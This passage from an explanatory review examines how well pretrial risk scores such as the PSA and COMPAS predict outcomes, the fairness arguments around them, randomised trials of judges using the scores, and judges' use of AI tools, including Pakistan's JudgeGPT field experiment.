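Researchers therefore prefer AUC, which measures how often a score ranks a person who had the outcome above one who did not. The violence flag had an AUC of 0.524, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges. New Jersey still uses it and recommends detention for defendants who have a flag and a current violent charge. The Oregon result does not show how well that combination works in New Jersey, but it is a good reason to test it there.

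The other two scores do better. In Multnomah County the AUC was 0.633 for missing court and 0.658 for a new arrest. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.713 and 0.678 for the same two scores, and 0.584 for the violence flag, in 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts. These figures are typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, in which AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. In another review, of nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.42 to 0.82, but it narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

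Whether an AUC counts as good depends partly on the labels researchers use. Lovins and Magnuson class anything from 0.61 to 0.64 as "acceptable", while Severson and colleagues use benchmarks under which values from 0.56 to 0.63 are poor. If we take pairs in which one person had the predicted outcome and the other did not, a score with an AUC of 0.65 ranks the wrong person as higher risk in about a third of them. That is accurate enough to help a court decide who gets extra reminders, but it is a weak basis for jailing someone.

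Results also vary by place. In Multnomah County, the score for missed court dates predicted poorly in felony cases (AUC 0.587), but New Mexico's much better result came entirely from felony cases. A court cannot assume that a tool will perform as well locally as it did elsewhere.

### What a score of 6 means

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. If a program doubled every defendant's estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the estimates would be wrong. A court that reads scores as probabilities also needs calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, but few validation studies report it.

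The same PSA score can correspond to different arrest rates in different places. Tuolumne County's matrix gives people with the highest new-arrest score a 47 percent chance of staying free of arrest, which implies a 53 percent risk. The county took that figure from the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, and plans to replace it with local data. At the same score, the observed rate of new arrests was 40 percent in New Mexico and 32 percent in Multnomah County, and Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* implies 30 percent. If Tuolumne's highest-scoring defendants are arrested at the same rate as Multnomah's, the matrix overstates their risk by about 20 percentage points.

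Part of the gap may exist because Multnomah County counted only new jail bookings, while the New Mexico study counted any new arrest or charge. A judge who sees "47% likely arrest free" has no way of knowing which events were counted.

### Where to draw the line

To act on a score, a court has to choose a cut-off. The table shows the results each cut-off would give in the New Mexico data if everyone at or above it were predicted to miss court. The percentages are calculated from the appearance rates that Severson and colleagues published for each score.

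| Cut-off | People flagged | Detection rate: flagged, among those who missed court | False positive rate: flagged, among those who appeared | Precision: missed court, among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 710 | 14% | 4% | 52% |
| 5 | 1,714 | 33% | 10% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,914 | 49% | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 4,927 | 70% | 37% | 38% |

No cut-off avoids both kinds of error. Lowering it from 5 to 4 flags another 1,200 people, of whom about 440 missed court and 760 appeared. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to flag someone wrongly compared with missing someone. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, express this as a total cost:

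cost = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

Here a false negative is a person the court treats as safe who then misses a hearing, and ℓ is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. In New Mexico, moving the cut-off from 5 to 4 lowers the total only if ℓ is below about 0.58 (440 divided by 760). If a flag means an extra text message, ℓ is close to zero and the lower cut-off is clearly better. If it means weeks in jail, most people would put ℓ far above 0.58. Data cannot determine ℓ, so judges or legislators should choose it, not the statisticians who build the tool.

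### What the records leave out

All these figures depend on records that measure the outcome imperfectly. New arrests, for example, differ from new crimes because police never learn of many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. Police also make more arrests where they patrol more, so a score that predicts arrests well may partly predict where they patrol.

Missed hearings are easier to record, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more trust in studies that use them. But the PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, and some judges are more forgiving than others. Lovins and Magnuson suggest that this may be one reason the score worked poorly in felony cases.

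Poor record-keeping can also limit a study. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six New Mexico districts and could use only about a fifth, largely because the jail records were unreliable. Some release logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Race and ethnicity were missing for 65 percent of the remaining cases, so the researchers could not test whether the PSA works equally well for different racial groups.

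A court's response to a risk score can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a man with a high score would have missed his hearing, but he attends because of monthly check-ins. He then counts as a false positive, even though the score correctly predicted what he would have done without them.

The hardest problem, known as the selective labels problem, is that nobody can observe what detained people would have done if a court had released them. Because of it, the PSA's developers had to leave out about half of their cases. One remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. But a judge might detain a man who threatened a witness in front of her and release another man with an identical record. The released man's behaviour is then weak evidence of what the detained man would have done, because the score does not include the threat.

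### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about risk scores concerns race. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Angwin and colleagues concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

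Northpointe replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of Black and white defendants with high scores reoffended. Both claims can be true, because ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision. When one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a score that is equally precise for both groups will usually produce unequal false positive rates.

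The arithmetic follows from the definitions. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group with the outcome. Let PPV be the precision and TPR the detection rate. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a hypothetical example, a risk score has 60 percent precision and a 60 percent detection rate in each of two groups of 100 people, whose base rates are 40 and 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
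|---|---|---|
| People police will rearrest | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 24 | 12 |
| All people flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 40 | 20 |
| People flagged wrongly | 16 | 8 |
| People police will not rearrest | 60 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 16/60 = 26.7% | 8/80 = 10% |

Among people who would not have been rearrested, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B, although the score is equally precise for both groups. A court could lower Group A's false positive rate to 10 percent without losing precision by flagging only 15 of its members, nine correctly and six wrongly. The score would then miss 31 of the 40 members who are rearrested, instead of 16. Precision, the false positive rate and the share of rearrests missed can all be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a score that never flags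 anyone wrongly.

A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, which favours equal precision, whereas a defendant who would have returned to court cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. Mathematics cannot settle which measure should take priority. The base rates are also disputable, because they come from arrests. If police watch one group more closely, part of the difference in arrest rates reflects policing, and a score can predict arrests equally precisely for both groups while overstating how often the more closely watched group offends.

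Removing race from the formula does not solve the problem. Neither the PSA nor COMPAS uses race, but both use facts that correlate with it. For example, the PSA adds points for youth, and Black defendants in American data are younger on average.

Most validation studies do not test for the unequal false positive rates that ProPublica found. Lovins and Magnuson report similar AUCs for predicting missed court dates among white, Black and Hispanic defendants (0.630, 0.607 and 0.635), but do not report false positive rates by race. A review of 11 studies found pretrial tools generally comparable across racial groups, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that it relied on the measure Northpointe favoured and that testing for equal error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

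The same score can correspond to different risks in two groups even when their AUCs are similar. Lovins and Magnuson conclude that the PSA works similarly for men and women, with AUCs of 0.639 and 0.619 for missing court. This means the score ranks women against other women about as well as it ranks men against other men. But in the county they studied, women were considerably more likely to miss court than men with the same score. Among people with the lowest score, 21.3 percent of women missed court compared with 12.7 percent of men, and among those with the highest, 56 percent of women did compared with 40 percent of men.

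### Laypeople against COMPAS

None of the studies cited so far shows whether a score predicts better than a judge. Lovins and Magnuson state that pretrial tools predict better than professional judgement alone, and Severson and colleagues write much the same about clinical judgement. Both rely on earlier research for this, and neither compared the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) with the judges who use it.

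The simplest way to compare people with a program is to give both the same facts. In 2018 Dressel and Farid recruited laypeople online, showed them short descriptions of real defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants were about as accurate as the risk-scoring program COMPAS. This seemed to suggest that the program added nothing.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this result probably came from the study's design. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could adjust. Judges rarely get such feedback, and when they do it comes months later. In two studies from 2020 that gave no immediate feedback, people predicted considerably worse.

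These experiments make a fair comparison, but their participants were not judges and saw only a few relevant facts, clearly presented. A real judge also sees police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner, which can help or distract, so the experiments could overstate or understate how well judges predict.

### Replaying New York's bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied judges' release decisions in New York City. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, then simulated what would have happened if the model's predictions had determined who was released.

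Comparing risk scores with judges' decisions is difficult for two reasons. A judge may detain someone for reasons other than risk, which would make a sound decision look like a bad prediction. New York bail law reduces this problem by requiring judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will not return to court. The other difficulty is selective labels, meaning that researchers can observe whether defendants return to court only if judges release them. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by using the courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges.

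In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Defendants are assigned to judges by chance, so the two groups are alike. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they can observe, and use the model to pick the ten riskiest to detain. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model's selection was better with the same number of people in jail.

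This works only for defendants whom at least some judges released. For those whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to assume how the defendants would have behaved if released, and they tried several assumptions.

The model could have reduced crime, which here mostly means missed hearings, by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or cut the number detained by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could have made such gains while reducing racial disparities. Strict judges detained extra defendants from all levels of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people accused of something serious as high-risk.

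Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, without any information about who missed court. It reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that the judges' inconsistency was part of the problem. The model presumably learned their general approach without the variation from one case to the next.

These gains are an upper estimate of what a court could expect. They assume that the model replaces the judge, but in practice a judge sees the score and may ignore it. They also come from a custom model that courts don't use. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues found that automatically following PSA recommendations would have led to worse decisions than judges made unaided. Both results can be true because the PSA is much simpler than the custom model and its recommendations also reflect local policy.

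Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and found that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the cases in which judges made such mistakes was better than leaving every decision to judges. Whether replacing judges in all cases was also better depended on how one weighs detention against misconduct.

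Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had followed a sentencing tool's recommendations. They tentatively estimated that there would have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The estimate depends on the assumption that imprisoned people, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same score, which fails if judges notice things the score leaves out.

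### Do judges already follow formulas?

If judges already decide by a simple formula, a risk score might do little more than replace one formula with another. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such formulas in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money.

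For each magistrate, the researchers searched for short decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. They first set aside the decisions that none of a magistrate's best trees could explain, about 18 percent of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions.

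The 85 percent figure makes the magistrates look more mechanical than they are, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that did not fit. For a magistrate with an average share of unexplained decisions, matching 85 percent of the rest means matching about 70 percent overall. Simple accuracy would also mislead, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases, and always predicting refusal would be right that often. Manchanda and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives refusals and grants equal weight. Some trees do well on it, including one magistrate's tree that scored 93 percent.

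The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the unexplained decisions and found no sign of arbitrariness. Some were recording errors. In others, the magistrate knew something that wasn't in the data, such as a charge in another county or how violent an assault had been. In one case, a defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The PSA would count that as a missed hearing if the court had issued a warrant, but a magistrate who hears the explanation can disregard it.

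The magistrates' formulas also differed from one another. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate's decisions agreed with his or her own earlier ones 76 percent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The outcome therefore depended partly on who heard the case. The researchers did not check whether the people released came back to court, so their data cannot show whether some magistrates were worse at predicting or just less willing to take risks.

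## Do judges decide better when they see a risk score?

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial to compare judges' decisions in real cases with and without a risk score. The trial tested the PSA, the nine-factor pretrial score, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

### The Dane County trial

People arrested and held in Dane County go before a court commissioner, who acts as the judge. The commissioner either releases them on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return, or requires cash bail. Some people pay the bail and are released.

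In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout only for even-numbered cases. It contained the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's own matrix. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only the clerk knew the next number.

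In both groups the judge read a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added that the person had a job or family in the area, neither of which the PSA considers. The researchers then recorded missed hearings, new arrests, new arrests for violence and days in jail.

The most detailed analyses cover 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year, about 40 percent of all its cases. A summary of the final report covers the whole trial.

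### Counting mistakes that nobody can observe

A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again without it. Only the first kind of mistake shows up in the court's records, which is known as the selective labels problem.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai and colleagues solve this problem with the random assignment. Because chance decided who was in which group, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge either gave such a person a signature bond, which was correct, or required cash bail, which was unnecessary. So if the PSA raises the share of correct signature bonds by one percentage point, it must lower the share of unnecessary cash bail by the same amount. The researchers can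 measure this change without knowing how much unnecessary bail there was to begin with.

The first-year counts show how this works.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, the share of cases in which a signature bond was followed by an arrest fell by 1.1 percentage points. Correct signature bonds rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary cash bail fell by the same amount. If both mistakes count equally, the judge's error rate fell by slightly less than 2 points. Based on these counts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

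Imai and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the defendants' records. They found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake, overall, by race or by sex. The first year's data therefore do not show that the PSA helped, but they cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the judge made the final decision in every case. When the judge's decision matched the recommendation, both were right or both were wrong. When the judge gave a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, the defendant's later record shows which was right. The difficult cases are those in which the judge required cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. For these, the researchers calculated a best and a worst case for the PSA, and used data from both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

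Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA recommendation every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The PSA and the judge did not clearly differ in signature bonds followed by an arrest. The judge alone was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly preferable at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The recommendations of Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts as the PSA, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

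### Different decisions, same outcomes

The judge often agreed with the PSA without seeing it. Imai and colleagues found that the judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in about 30 percent of the cases without a printout. These were not overrides, since the judge didn't know the recommendation. With the printout, they differed in 24.5 percent of cases, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

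The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, so the PSA changed who got them more than how many people received them. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the same kind of shift in the complete trial. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 58 percent received signature bonds without the PSA and 45 percent with it. Most of the others had to post bail of $500 or less.

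These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. In the complete trial, police arrested 28 percent of people in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group, a difference that chance can explain. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

The PSA may have made bail more consistent. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found in the first year's data that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the judge had the printout. A county that wants similar defendants to receive similar bail might value this even if arrests do not fall, but the trial provides no evidence that the more uniform decisions were better.

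### The Utah trial

A newer trial in four Utah counties found a larger effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from the trial. Judges made the initial decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or the lawyers. The trial randomised whether each file included the PSA.

Judges released 18.3 percent of people without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. They were still much stricter than the recommendations. When the PSA recommendation was release without bail, judges released the person about 20 percent of the time if they had not seen it and about 28 percent if they had.

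The PSA recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County but more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, so the difference must come from other things, such as the local matrices, the defendants and the judges' habits. A county therefore cannot learn from another county's trial whether the PSA will lead its judges to release more people or fewer.

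The extra releases in Utah did not clearly lead to more crime. A rough calculation from the published shares gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Imai and colleagues conclude that whether the PSA improved decisions depends on how one weighs the harms involved. The case for showing judges the score is stronger when a court considers imposing cash bail more harmful.

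### Evidence from other courts

Most other studies compare courts before and after they adopted a risk score, or compare judges who use it in different ways. These studies cover more places and longer periods than the trials, but changes other than the score can affect their results.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but that the number of people released rose only slightly. The change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and arrests before trial also rose.

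Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with its recommendations and also studied what judges actually did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often overrode the recommendations and that the score's influence declined over time. Judges gave defendants who were employed or married more lenient sentences than recommended, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendation implied.

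A study from the research organisation RAND is more favourable to risk scores. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely did. Yet their defendants were no more likely to reoffend, and racial disparities in detention were smaller.

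Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could follow more recommendations without harming public safety. This is plausible, but a lenient judge will agree with most recommendations to release even without reading them. The comparison may therefore show the effects of leniency more than those of the score. The researchers also could not explain half of the variation between judges by anything they observed, such as a judge's age or previous occupation.

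The effect of a risk score can also be hard to separate from the effects of other reforms. *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the PSA's development, describes a study of more than 60,000 people in North Carolina. After the county adopted the PSA, courts used less money bail and released more people, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. But the county had also trained its judges and changed other policies, so the study cannot show how much the PSA contributed.

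Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies. Risk assessment was associated with lower odds of imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If 50 percent of offenders would otherwise go to prison, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that about 39 percent would. If 30 percent would otherwise reoffend, a ratio of 0.85 means that about 27 percent would. These would be worthwhile gains, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. The two randomised trials deserve more weight, although they cover only bail and one tool.

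### When is an override an improvement?

Anyone who wants judges to follow a risk score more often must assume that most of their overrides are mistakes. Angelova and colleagues (2025), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, tested this assumption on 62 judges. Like the New York bail study, theirs relied on the random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse.

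The researchers then collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

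So having more information than the algorithm helps only judges who know which parts of it matter. A rule against overrides would stop good overrides as well as bad ones. A court could instead tell its judges which of their usual reasons for overriding have proved predictive. But the study covered only 62 judges, so its list of good and bad reasons is tentative, and another court should check it against its own cases.

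Laboratory experiments can test how people use an algorithm's advice when they have no information beyond what the algorithm has. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked participants to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They could have matched the score's accuracy by copying it, so their adjustments made the predictions worse.

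The advice also affected racial groups differently. It reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but participants tended to respond to it by raising their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white defendants. A score can therefore have unequal effects because of how people use it, even if its errors are equal across groups. The participants were not judges and their decisions did not affect anyone's freedom, so the experiment shows that this problem can occur but does not show how common it is in court.

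### Why might a good score change so little?

One reason is that judges have aims other than preventing missed hearings and new arrests. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often showed leniency to young offenders, who have a high risk of reoffending. A judge may accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes him less blameworthy. If the judge overrides the score for that reason, the decision looks like a prediction error in the data, but a more accurate score would not change it.

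Judges also know things that the score leaves out, as the study of overrides shows. And a score cannot change a decision that already matches it. In Dane County, about 70 percent of decisions matched the PSA's recommendation before the judge saw it, so the PSA could change at most 30 percent.

The PSA may also have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, as Danser and colleagues suggest. They found that the rate of missed hearings there rose only modestly from the lower scores to the higher ones.

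Their other explanation would apply even to a perfect score. They estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people in Dane County. For the other 95 percent, the judge's decision made no difference to whether they missed court or committed a crime.

As a rough calculation, suppose the PSA changes 6 percent of decisions and bail affects the outcome for 5 percent of people. If these two groups overlap only by chance, the PSA changes the outcome in 0.3 percent of cases. A trial would need more than 300,000 cases in each arm to detect a difference that small in the arrest rate. The lack of any change in arrests is therefore weak evidence that judges ignored the score or used it badly.

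In the Utah study, Imai and colleagues argue that risk scores answer the wrong question. A score estimates what a person will do if released without bail, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would make a difference. They distinguish four types of defendant:

| Type | Released without bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
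| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

Someone of the backlash type might commit a crime because paying bail has left him short of money. A perfect risk score would give the preventable and hopeless types the same high number, and the safe and backlash types the same low one. Judges could not tell from the score which high-risk people are the preventable type, the only one that cash bail helps with. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that estimates the probability of each type. They have not built one, and doing so would be difficult because nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail.

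### How a trial can change the judge's behaviour

The standard analysis of the Dane County trial assumes that showing a judge a risk score in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They report that a single judge made all the decisions in the published data and saw a score in about half of the cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone alike might ignore the scores because the other cases lack them. If the county later provided scores in every case, the same judge might start to rely on them.

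Raji and Liu model this with a simple formula:

chance of following the score when it differs from the judge's own view = b + a × share of cases with a score

Here b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the score, and a is how much that willingness grows as scores become more common. Suppose b is 0.2, a is 0.4, and following every recommendation would raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points. If half the cases have a score, the judge follows it 40 percent of the time when the two disagree, and cash bail rises by 4 points. If every case has a score, the judge follows it 60 percent of the time, and cash bail rises by 6 points. A trial that provides scores in half the cases would therefore miss a third of the effect of providing them in every case.

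The bias can also go the other way. A judge who can respond to only so many warnings may pay less attention to each one as they become more common. A trial that provides scores in half of cases would then overstate the effect of providing them in every case. The cut-off for calling someone high-risk also matters, because a lower one produces more warnings. A judge who learns that the score has often been wrong may also trust it less.

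Imai and colleagues tested whether the order of cases mattered in the Dane County data and found no significant influence between cases. Raji and Liu point out that reordering the cases leaves the share of cases with a score at one half, so the test could not detect a judge who responds to that share.

Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate other trial designs. In one simulation, changing how scores were divided among judges changed the estimated effect for non-white women by a factor of up to ten, but made little difference for white men. The data included only 154 non-white women. The simulations show how much the design could distort a result if judges behave as assumed, but no trial has yet tested whether they do.

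### What would a more convincing trial look like?

A better trial would randomly assign judges as well as cases, as Raji and Liu recommend. It could divide judges into three groups:

| Group of judges | Cases with a score |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A random half |
| C | All |

Comparing groups A and C would show the effect of using the score in every case, which a county needs to know before buying it. Comparing group A with the group B cases that had no score would show whether seeing scores in some cases changes a judge's decisions in others. Comparing group C with the group B cases that had a score would show whether judges respond differently when every case has one.

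This design needs many judges, probably dozens, because judges differ so much. If one group included several strict judges, their strictness could be mistaken for an effect of the score. Courts could reduce this problem by recording each judge's decisions for some months beforehand and splitting similar judges between the groups. They should also assign cases to judges at random, so that researchers can tell good overrides from bad ones.

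Before starting a trial, the court should check that the score predicts well in its own past cases, since a trial of a poor predictor would mostly confirm that it is poor. Judges or legislators should also decide in advance how much weight to give each of the two kinds of mistake. If they wait for the results, each side can pick the weighting that favours its view, and the Utah trial shows that the conclusion can depend on the weighting.

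In a random sample of cases, judges could record a provisional decision before they see the score, then a final one with a short reason for any override. Comparing the two would show which decisions the score changed. The procedure should be limited to a sample because people who have written down a decision may be reluctant to change it.

The trial should measure days in jail and missed hearings as well as arrests, because a bail decision affects time in jail more directly than crime. It should also run for several years. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied less on risk scores over time, so a six-month trial could show an effect that would soon disappear.

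## What do language models add for judges and officials?

A risk score gives a judge one number, and only in certain kinds of case. Language models read and write text, so they can help with work that takes up much more of the day, such as finding the relevant law, reading files and drafting.

In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed 502 randomly selected US federal judges about AI, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. LawNext reports that 61.6 percent of those who replied used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4 percent used one daily and another 17 percent weekly.

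| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| Drafting letters and other documents not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

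These judges use AI mainly to find and read things. The 1.8 percent in the last two rows amounts to about two judges each.

The share of judges who report using AI depends on what they are asked. The 61.6 percent figure comes from a question with a list of products, which included the AI features of legal databases such as Westlaw, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. When the researchers asked about tasks instead, 50.9 percent of judges said they did not use AI in their work. Some judges may not think of a search feature in a familiar database as AI. The margin of error is about 9 points, which does not account for the possibility that judges with strong views on AI were more likely to reply.

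State courts seem to be at a similar stage. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that roughly a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered a records request were using AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

### How an assistant answers a legal question

Legal research assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, answering from passages that the software fetches for each question. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, describe one in detail. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts, with the country's judicial academy. When a judge types a question, it works as follows:

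1. The software chooses search terms from the question.
2. It searches 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes, split beforehand into passages of about two pages. It ranks the passages by keyword, giving more weight to rare words.
3. It adds the ten highest-ranked passages, about 20 pages in all, to the judge's question.
4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes an answer, with footnotes that open the passages. A hidden instruction tells the model to cite only the cases it has received.

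Errors can enter at every step. Suppose the adjudicator in the pay-cut claim asks a tool like this whether a pay cut can be good cause for quitting. If the judgment in the welder's case refers to a "reduction in wages", a keyword search for "pay cut" may miss it. The collection of judgments may also be out of date. JudgeGPT's collection ends in 2024, so it could not find a 2025 decision that overruled an earlier one.

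A passage can also mislead when it is separated from the rest of the judgment. For example, it might set out the employer's argument but omit the court's reasons for rejecting it, which come three pages later. Finally, the model can misread a passage or fill a gap with something it learned in training.

An adjudicator can catch some of these errors by opening the cases cited in the footnotes and checking whether they support the answer. But the footnotes don't show cases that the search missed, and the adjudicator would have to repeat the research to find them.

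### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and colleagues tested JudgeGPT in what they describe as the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its trial courts have a long backlog. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups. The last two columns show how much more each of the other two groups used JudgeGPT than the control group, which had no access.

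| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | – | – |

Both courses had six lectures with assignments. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and repeatedly checked its answers against the sources. Judges who received the tool without this training hardly used it.

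The training also shifted judges' prompts towards improving text and summarising, and away from open questions of law, where the course had warned that fabrications were most likely. Even so, in nearly 60 percent of all prompts, judges asked the model to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked it to carry out something they had already decided, such as formatting an order. In another fifth, they handed over a substantial part of the job, for instance by asking which decision was right or requesting reasons with little guidance.

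Summarising is riskier than the course suggested. A summary that leaves out a decisive fact reads as well as a complete one, and the judge can find the omission only by going back to the file. Checking a paragraph the model has improved is easier, because the judge can compare it with the original in a minute.

### Did JudgeGPT clear more cases?

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that courts in a district with the median share of trained judges resolved 6.3 percent more cases than they would have without any trained judges. That is 1,848 extra cases a year, compared with an average of about 29,200 per district.

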